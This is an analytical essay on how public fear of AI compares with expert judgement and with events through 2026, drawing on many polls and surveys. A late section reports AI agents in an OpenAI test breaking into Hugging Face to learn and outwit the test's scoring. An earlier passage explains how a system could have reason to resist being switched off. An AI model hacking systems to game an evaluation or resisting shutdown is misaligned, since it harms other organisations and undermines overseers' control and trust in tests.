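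Some of the increase since 2021 may come from a change in the question's wording. Roser points out that Pew first asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, which makes AI sound fairly harmless.

Quinnipiac's figures rose by 11 points between spring 2025 and spring 2026, while Pew's barely changed. Both can be right, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 can't show greater fear on Pew's scale but can still change their mind about whether AI will harm them. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also describes a recent increase. So it isn't clear whether public worry levelled off in 2023 or is still growing, and the result of comparing it with the growth of the danger could depend on which poll is used.

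### How many people fear extinction

In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned (38 and 35 per cent respectively). Two weeks later, only 33 per cent of people in the ABC poll saw a high risk of human extinction.

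These answers don't conflict. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3 per cent could reasonably be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival without calling the risk high. The 73 per cent therefore includes people who think a catastrophe is very unlikely.

Polls with different wording are also poor evidence of a trend. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. Some of the difference between 46 and 73 per cent may be a real increase, but it is much easier to be concerned about something that "could potentially threaten" survival than about something that will end it. YouGov also asked about other possible causes of extinction, and at least four worried more people than AI did.

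People in the ABC poll rated some AI risks higher than others. The share who saw a high risk was 73 per cent for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent for the loss of many jobs, 62 per cent for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54 per cent for greater inequality. The share for extinction was well below all of these.

Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a separate poll, although a majority there worried about both.

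### What people say in their own words

If people feel a danger they can't explain, they should have trouble telling a pollster why they are worried. In a June 2025 Pew survey, 57 per cent of adults rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, and 25 per cent said the same of the benefits. Pew then asked people to write down the main reason for their rating.

In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 27 per cent of those who saw high risks wrote that AI would weaken people's abilities or relationships. One woman thought overcoming hardship forms character. A schoolteacher feared children would hand over the difficult part of learning to AI. Another 18 per cent mentioned false information, 17 per cent people's ability to control AI, and 11 per cent crime and other misuse.

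Most of these are clear reasons, and several have little to do with catastrophe. Only a small part of the public gave loss of control as a main reason:

57% who saw high risks × 17% who mentioned control = about 10% of adults

Even that 10 per cent includes people with more ordinary worries. The man Pew quotes as an example wrote that society would be too slow to regulate AI, and he did not mention machines seizing power.

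The other 90 per cent may also worry about losing control, since Pew asked only for the main reason. A father who worries a little about extinction but much more about his son's laziness would probably have written about his son. Someone who gave a sensible reason may also have had the feeling first and found the reason only when Pew asked. But if most people had a strong, specific sense that AI might escape human control, more of them would probably have mentioned it.

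Polls can get very different answers about AI and jobs depending on how they ask. Only 9 per cent of those who saw high risks brought up job losses without prompting, according to New Space Economy (2025), yet large majorities expect fewer jobs when a pollster raises the subject. People can sincerely expect job losses even if other risks come to mind first.

The same Pew survey, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), asked where AI should be used. Of the adults surveyed, 73 per cent said that AI should have no role in advising people about their faith in God, and 66 per cent said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love. About two thirds accepted at least a small role for it in developing medicines. Yet a mistake in a medicine could kill people, while a bad matchmaking program probably would not. This supports the view that public unease is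 about more than the risk of death. People may also object to machines taking part in the most personal areas of life.

### Sixteen worries or one

In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking instead gave people a list of worries. According to Travis M.'s *Study Report*, the researchers searched the internet for common concerns about AI, chose 16, and asked 403 Americans to rate each from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned).

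Misinformation ranked as the top concern, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job losses. Superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at everything, ranked only thirteenth. The average rating was at least "somewhat concerned" for every item except the suffering of AI systems, which ranked last.

People who worried about one item tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers. Travis M. takes this as evidence of an overall level of concern about AI. If so, many people may have a general bad feeling about AI that raises their rating of whatever danger someone mentions, as the affect heuristic predicts.

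The correlations have other possible explanations. Some people choose high numbers on any questionnaire. Others might reasonably worry about scams, job losses and surveillance together because they think nobody will make AI companies behave. The participants came from an online recruitment service rather than a random sample, so the ranking may not hold for the whole country.

The study could not measure worry about how data centres affect the places where companies build them, because its list of worries left this out. Travis M. says this complaint became more common while the study was under way. In the ABC poll a year later, about two thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres.

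Together, the two studies suggest that most worried people can explain at least part of their worry, and that a more general feeling also affects their answers. People mention fear of extinction mainly when a pollster suggests it. The fear may still be sincere, but a poll in which 73 per cent say they are concerned about human survival is poor evidence that they had sensed a threat to it before they were asked.

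### Distrust, jobs and politics

A lot of the worry is about the people in charge. Only 24 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. CBS News (2026) reports that in a poll that May, two thirds doubted that government policy would ensure people use AI appropriately, and these doubters were especially likely to expect job losses. Large majorities also thought that AI companies encourage the use of AI to gain power and to replace workers.

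This fits the idea that people judge AI partly from their experience with powerful organisations. But the polls don't show whether distrust of the companies makes people afraid of AI or fear of AI makes them distrust the companies. Someone who dislikes large companies could also report both distrust and fear without having thought much about AI.

The September CBS poll found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about its other effects. Fear for their own jobs can't fully explain this pessimism, because people worry more about everyone else than about themselves. In the ABC poll, 50 per cent said AI was good for them personally, even though 57 per cent called it bad for society. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43 per cent of participants were more concerned about society than about their own lives, and only 2.4 per cent were more concerned about themselves. Most people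 therefore seem to base their fears on what they have heard, or on their own reasoning about what AI will do to others, rather than on harm it has done to them.

Political loyalty also seems to matter, and more than it used to. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70 per cent of Donald Trump's voters saw AI as a threat to humanity, compared with 60 per cent of Joe Biden's, according to NTD's *Majority of Americans Believe AI Threatens Humanity's Future, Poll Finds*. By October 2026 the order had reversed, with 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans telling the ABC poll that there was a high risk of extinction. Pew's figures are easier to compare because it asked the same question in 2025 and 2026. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. A year later the figures were 49 and 56 per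 cent.

AI that wiped out humanity would kill Republicans and Democrats alike, so the new gap between them can't come from a difference in the danger they face. One likely cause is that Trump, as president, has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Some of his supporters may have believed him, and some of his opponents may have concluded the opposite. The polls can't confirm this, but they do suggest that what people say about AI depends partly on what they think of the politicians who talk about it.

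### Films, news and use

Many people use films to describe the danger. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a notable share of the written answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, also brought up *The Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI. But his main concern, a line of self-driving trucks going up and down the motorway day and night, did not come from that film.

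People may mention a film because it frightened them or because it is a quick way to describe a fear they have for other reasons. Either way, both films came out before 1987, so they can't explain why concern jumped between 2022 and 2023.

News coverage is a more likely cause of the jump. Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023) compared polls from 2021 and 2023 and found that Americans had become much more wary of AI, although they did not report knowing more about it or encountering it more often in daily life. If people's own experience had not changed, what they heard from others probably had. This reasoning relies only on elimination, and people may not notice how often they use AI. Most Americans also do not feel that the media have exaggerated. In Pew's 2025 survey, 36 per cent said that what they had heard or read made AI seem a smaller deal than it really is, and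 21 per cent said it made AI seem a bigger one.

People who use AI are somewhat less afraid of it. In April 2026, Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears found that 46 per cent of weekly users were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, compared with 55 per cent of people who never use it, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Using AI may reassure people, or frightened people may avoid it.

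Quinnipiac's headline on its March poll said that Americans' use of AI had increased while their views of it had soured. If using AI strongly reassured people, worry should have fallen as use spread. Young adults are even clearer evidence against this explanation. CBS notes that they report using and understanding AI more than older people do, yet in the ABC poll 65 per cent of Americans under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over.

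### What happens when people hear more

Correlations like these don't show what causes what, so experiments are more useful. The Clearer Thinking study included an experiment in which 203 randomly chosen participants read a one-sentence definition of each danger and a longer description, while the other 200 read only the definitions. The longer text on scams, for example, described criminals who clone a child's voice and phone the parents for money.

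The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This counts somewhat against the theory that vivid details drive fear of AI. But the study was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect, and most participants had probably heard many such stories already. People who said they knew more about AI were neither more nor less concerned, though only ten of the 403 participants called themselves experts.

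A longer and more forceful argument may have more effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then discussed the argument with him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions.

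In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They asked people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and the researchers calculated averages from the midpoints.

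Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The results varied with how much people had already heard about the argument.

| Had heard about the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
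| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, people's estimates of the danger had no significant relation to how familiar they were with the argument. Clark would predict this, but it may also reflect who came. Few people attend an evening talk on why AI will kill everyone unless the subject already interests or worries them. If calm newcomers stayed at home, the newcomers in the audience would look as worried as the people who had studied the argument, even if newcomers in general are not. Only one of the 89 had heard nothing about the argument.

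The shift after the talk is also hard to interpret. The study had no comparison group that heard a different speaker or a talk on another subject. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, and some people may have given a higher number because they had just spent an hour listening to him. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the problems of self-selection and social pressure. They questioned people straight after the event, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

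Even so, the newcomers' estimates moved by 12 points, and they gained the most confidence. If they had already sensed the full danger, an explanation should have given them words for it without changing their estimates much. They also ended the evening with higher estimates than people who knew the subject better. Perhaps those people had already taken the argument into account or knew more objections to it. Clark could reply that dread is not a probability, and that someone may feel it long before they can put a number on the danger.

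### Fear before the machines

Americans feared AI long before it was common. Monmouth University asked about AI in spring 2015, more than seven years before ChatGPT's release, and repeated its questions in January 2023, about two months after the release. One question came from a 1987 survey by Cambridge Reports. Monmouth University Poll (2023) gives the results.

| What people said | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
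|---|---|---|---|
| AI would do more harm than good to society | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| AI would do more good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| Machines that think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy | not asked | 72% | 73% |
| Such machines would hurt people's quality of life | not asked | 54% | 56% |
| Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race | not asked | 44% | 55% |

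In 2015, 30 per cent of Americans had not heard the term "artificial intelligence". In a Monmouth University poll, 47 per cent of those who had heard nothing about recent developments in AI worried that it threatened the existence of the human race, compared with 44 per cent of those who had heard a lot. This is the best polling evidence that people can fear AI before they know anything about it.

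It is weaker evidence that they had detected something. Before asking about the dangers, Monmouth's interviewers explained that people sometimes describe AI as "computers being able to think for themselves". No computer in 2015 fitted that description very well, so people who had never heard of AI were responding to the phrase, and probably to films it brought to mind. A town that always fears its dam gets no warning from that fear, and fear of AI that comes before the danger likewise counts as a warning only if people would have been calmer had there been no danger.

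The share of people who expected more harm than good stayed nearly constant between 1987 and 2023, while the technology changed enormously. This doesn't necessarily mean the public ignored the technology, because the question was hypothetical. Respondents were asked what would happen if scientists "really were able to develop" such computers. Someone who decided in 1987 that a thinking machine would do more harm than good had no reason to change their mind merely because engineers were getting closer to building one.

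Worry that AI could threaten human existence rose by more than sampling error is likely to explain, and the share who were very worried went from 16 to 25 per cent. Because the polls were eight years apart, they can't show when worry rose or whether ChatGPT contributed. In 2023, people who had followed news about AI closely were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing. Monmouth did not ask anyone in either year to explain their worry, so its polls can't distinguish worry that came from thinking about what a more capable machine might do from worry prompted by a film such as *The Terminator*.

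## Public worry about AI compared with expert judgement and with events

Polls can show that people worried about AI before they knew much about it, but not whether they were right to worry. To judge that, researchers can ask experts the same questions or compare the public's worries with later events. By autumn 2026 they could begin to do both.

### The same questions for the public and experts

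*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, conducted between August and October 2024. Pew found the experts among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. In the table, "highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

| What people said | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
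| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will have a good effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will have a good effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
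| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

The public and the experts disagree most about how much good AI will do. They largely agree about harms that were already visible in 2024, such as false information and biased decisions, and majorities of both thought the government would regulate AI too little. The public is sometimes less pessimistic than the experts. For example, 33 per cent of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62 per cent of the experts.

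Some of the disagreement about benefits may come from experience with chatbots. Pew Research Center found that 98 per cent of the experts had used one, compared with a third of the public. Among users, 61 per cent of experts and 33 per cent of the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful. Experts may know how to get more out of them, or people who like AI may be more likely to choose a career in it.

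Pew did not weight the experts' answers, so the results represent only the experts who replied. Among them, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a good effect on the country. The overall figure of 56 per cent implies that about three quarters of them were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50 per cent, still nearly three times the public's 17 per cent.

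On some questions, experts' views depend more on who employs them. Sixty per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59 per cent of the public and 39 per cent of experts at private companies. On this question, the public disagrees mainly with experts who work in industry.

People can also make the same forecast and still disagree about what to do. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. Asked by what year AI systems were 50 per cent likely to be able to feel or perceive anything, both groups gave a median answer of 2050. Yet 41 per cent of the public thought developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17 per cent of the researchers. The public's greater caution here can't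 come from expecting such systems much sooner.

### What each group expects and how much it minds

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compares the 1,100 Germans described earlier with 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany. Each person rated 15 statements about AI, chosen at random from the same set of 71. The scale runs from −100 (will not happen, or very bad) to +100 (will happen, or very good).

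| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Good or bad, experts | Good or bad, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 | +3 | −34 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | +26 | −48 | −44 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
| Average of all 71 statements | +25 | +13 | −4 | −20 |

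German experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, but on average they did not think this would be bad, while the public thought it would be very bad. In Pew's survey, American experts were less likely than the public to expect fewer jobs. The questions differ, because AI could destroy many jobs without reducing the total if it created as many new ones.

The public rated loss of control of AI and extinction as more likely than the experts did, but its answers were generally closer to the middle of the scale. It rated the destruction of humanity as no worse than personal loneliness, which is hard to take literally. (Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negatively than the experts about AI destroying humanity, but their figures show the reverse.) People who answer quickly and avoid the ends of a scale will seem to think extinction fairly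 likely even if they hardly believe in it.

That can't fully explain the gap over losing control of AI, because the public rated this as more likely than the average statement, while the experts rated it as much less likely than average. But only about 25 experts rated each statement (119 × 15 ÷ 71), so their figures for any one statement are rough.

The public and experts ranked possible AI developments fairly similarly, both by how likely they were (a correlation of 0.73) and by how good or bad they would be (0.86), but the public was more worried overall.

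People who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, and this correlation was stronger among the public (−0.64) than among the experts (−0.30). That would be expected if the public relied more on a general feeling about AI. Experts who thought the developments more likely also tended to think them more beneficial (0.40), but not reliably more risky (0.14). They may have good reasons for this, or it may be wishful thinking.

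### What researchers mention without prompting

Ananya Karanam and her colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" She read and sorted nearly 4,000 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk.

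Karanam takes this as a correction to headlines about extinction. It does correct the idea that most researchers think about extinction all day, but the question asked only for their greatest worry. Her categories also separate related answers. Another 4.0 per cent worried most about keeping AI under control and in line with human values, and 1.0 per cent about people losing their power to act. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 8.4 per cent.

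The public's figure is similar: about 10 per cent of American adults mentioned control when Pew asked why they saw high risks. The two questions were not identical, but neither group often mentions losing control of AI unprompted, and both express much more concern about it when asked directly. A pollster's prompt therefore also affects the answers of people who know more about AI.

### How likely researchers think extinction is

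The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about extinction since 2016. It carried out the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher put the chance that future AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The average was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because some people gave very high numbers.

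The doubling of the median may reflect only a small change in opinion. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when only a few people change their minds. Researchers answered one of three versions of the question, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the medians for all three in 2023 were either 5 or 10 per cent. In the 2024 survey, 51 per cent of researchers gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, so the median would have been lower if slightly fewer had done so.

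The sample has weaknesses too. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal where AI Impacts found the researchers it contacted.

Some of the researchers' other answers are hard to reconcile. They gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view of when AI would become that capable.

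The researchers also disagree with each other. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of them put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 1 per cent or less, and a quarter at 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". That overstates the disagreement for the purpose of deciding on precautions, since even a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone would justify many of them. But it is a fair objection to treating the median as a measurement of the risk.

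Public polls usually express likelihood in words instead of numbers, which makes them even harder to compare with expert estimates. In October 2025, 53 per cent of the 1,770 Americans in a Yahoo News/YouGov poll thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). If "likely" means a chance above 50 per cent, most Americans are far more pessimistic than most researchers. But some people might call a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying "somewhat likely".

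### What experts know about this danger

An AI researcher may be skilled at building systems but know very little about the arguments that these systems could escape control. One of these arguments concerns instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims. For example, a system that has to book a flight can't do so once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on, and a system built for any other task would have the same reason.

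Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, 63 per cent of whom had never heard of instrumental convergence or had "only heard of" it. (His abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of the term, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Even so, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent thought that people generally overstate those risks, so about a fifth or more must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a danger can deserve attention and still be smaller than campaigners claim.

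Field found that experts who knew less about safety research tended to worry less, and suggests that some of their scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak (−0.23). Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Only about one in ten of the people he wrote to replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

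Field also had the experts read a short text, either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts clearly changed their views. This is only weak evidence against his own suggestion, because people learn little from one short text.

When the public disagrees with "AI experts" about extinction, it is often disagreeing with people who have not studied the question closely. That doesn't make the public right, since most of the public has not studied it either.

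Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that the large AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early information from training about later models. When their staff warn about AI, they may therefore be reacting to something real that nobody outside can check. But the companies also spend hundreds of billions of dollars making AI more powerful, and critics hear their warnings as hypocrisy or advertising.

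AI company staff disagree about the odds of human extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade admits that the interviewees are not typical. It found them through its own contacts, and many worked on safety.

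Early access to AI models gives people much better evidence about how quickly AI is improving than about whether it will kill everyone. An engineer can watch a model do something that last year's model could not, but, like everyone else, has never seen AI permanently take control.

### Worrying more while expecting less

If members of the public dread AI because they have sensed how powerful it will become, they should expect rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that tested this in April and May 2026. The survey collected forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting events. Some of the forecasts concerned a measure from the research organisation METR that rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert.

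| Forecast | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds at eight-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| AI will have a good effect on the United States over 20 years | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

The public expected the slowest progress and was the least hopeful about the result. It also expected AI to affect society less by 2040, and its estimate had barely changed in nine months, while the experts and superforecasters had raised theirs.

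AI passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year nearly eight months early. When the survey began, the best AI model could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 per cent success. On 8 May METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. The public's forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. The public expected AI to go from one and a half hours to three within about eight months, but then to take more than ten years to get from three to eight. The answer of 2037 for eight-hour tasks may simply mean "a long time from now".

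It isn't necessarily inconsistent to worry more while expecting less. In the following invented example, a member of the public thinks very powerful AI is half as likely as a specialist does, but thinks a disaster is more likely if it arrives:

specialist: 80% chance of very powerful AI × 10% chance that it causes a disaster = 8%

member of the public: 40% × 25% = 10%

Distrust of AI companies could explain the higher second figure, since people who think the companies won't stop in time should expect more disasters from the same AI. People can also fear harms that don't require powerful AI. Scammers can use today's voice-cloning software, and employers can replace staff with a program that does the job worse.

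The forecasts count against the idea that the public, as a group, noticed the speed of AI progress before the experts did. But group averages can hide differences between people. Among the Germans whom Brauner and colleagues questioned, people who expected more from AI also saw slightly more risk in it (a correlation of 0.21). So some people may dread AI because they expect it to become powerful, though this explains little of the difference between worried and calm people.

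### Jobs

Fear for jobs is easier to compare with events because governments and companies count employees. Monmouth's 2015 poll shows that the fear came before the events.

In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that AI had not displaced workers on a wide scale. However, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The gap alone is not proof that AI reduced their employment, since employers may have cut hiring in those jobs for other reasons.

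If AI did cause the gap, the public was right that some people would lose out, but the general loss of jobs that most Americans expect had not happened by then. Pew asked in 2024 about the next 20 years, so it is too early to call the fear a false alarm. But the fear is also weak evidence of danger, because about as many people feared for jobs in 2015, when they could not have been reacting to today's systems.

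Pew's polls give one sign that worry has followed harm. Concern has kept rising since 2023 among young adults, who include the group with the employment gap. They may be noticing what is happening to them and their friends, which would be a sensible response but not foresight. They may also see more news about AI.

A better test would compare occupations. The public and the experts both expected job losses among cashiers, but they disagreed sharply about truck drivers, and the public was more likely to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors. Employment records should eventually show which group ranked the occupations more accurately.

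### AI systems outside human control

In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Insider.gr, citing *Bloomberg*, reports that the researchers running the test had not known about the break-in. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had taken part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to outwit it.

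Polls had recorded fear of losing control of AI well before the incident. In the Yahoo News/YouGov poll of October 2025, 63 per cent of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. The German public had rated the same possibility as more likely than not at least a year and a half before the incident, while the German experts had rated it as unlikely.

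The incident partly supports the public on this point. AI systems did something serious that nobody had asked for, and the people in charge did not notice at once. But people later discovered the attack, investigated it and published their findings, so it was not the lasting loss of control described in the polls. It is also unclear whether the people who worried had anything like it in mind. The agents were apparently trying to do well in a test. That is closer to the specialists' argument, in which a system causes harm while pursuing a goal people gave it, than to a film in which machines turn against humanity. Specialists had therefore described this kind of danger more accurately than the public had, even if many AI researchers did not know the argument.

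If dread responds to danger, the disclosures should also have made people more worried. Yet the share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives did not rise between March and September 2026. This is a weak test, because an attack on a technology company has little to do with most people's daily lives. Questions about human survival are more relevant, but their wording has varied too much to show a trend. So far there is no good evidence that the incidents changed how much the public fears losing control.

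### Why nobody can score extinction

Extinction differs from job losses and hacking because nobody would be left to record that the pessimists were right. Survival tells us little in the meantime. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, another gives practically no chance, and we begin by thinking each equally likely to be right. If humanity is still here after ten years, the chance that the pessimist had the better estimate has fallen only slightly:

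0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1) = 47 per cent

Weather forecasters can show that it rains on about one in ten of the days when they forecast a 10 per cent chance of rain. Nobody can check an estimate of the risk from advanced AI this way, because there is no set of worlds with advanced AI to count. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but he also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

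Researchers can still score predictions about events less extreme than human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers outcomes that people will be able to check, such as whether large democracies have become authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters who do well on these questions deserve more attention when they predict extinction risk, but they could still be wrong, because an unprecedented disaster may not resemble the events they predicted well.

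### The agreement of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The head of an Anthropic safety team replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. Irving thought this was too little and said the companies could stop without waiting for each other.

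Other researchers also seem to want a slower pace. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of those questioned in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Most Americans had already said in October that AI was developing too fast. This agreement does not necessarily mean that the experts have confirmed what the public sensed all along.

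Agreement is strong evidence only if each side reached its view separately. Suppose the chance of some danger is 10 per cent, and a group is twice as likely to raise an alarm if the danger is real as if it is not. One group's alarm raises the chance to 18 per cent, and a second, independent alarm raises it to 31 per cent. If the second group is only repeating the first, the chance stays at 18 per cent.

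Americans who said in October that AI was moving too fast did so after weeks of warnings from the people who make it. Axios reported that the warnings Coxon set off drew 142 million views on X in about a day and a half. Public opinion may also have influenced the warnings. The companies were already worried that the public disliked AI and that both political parties would try to slow or stop it, so their leaders had a reason to sound cautious whatever they believed. Both the public and the companies had also heard about the July incident, which could have alarmed them in the same way.

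The public's earlier worry can't have come from the warnings of September 2026. But leading researchers, including Hinton and Bengio, had already signed a widely reported statement about the risk of extinction in May 2023, shortly before Pew recorded its large rise in concern. Brauner and colleagues cite Neri and Cozman, who argued that experts' public statements can make people more aware of existential risk even when no incident has occurred. The fears Monmouth recorded in 2015 are harder to trace to such statements, but they are also the least likely to have been a response to the systems that worry experts now.
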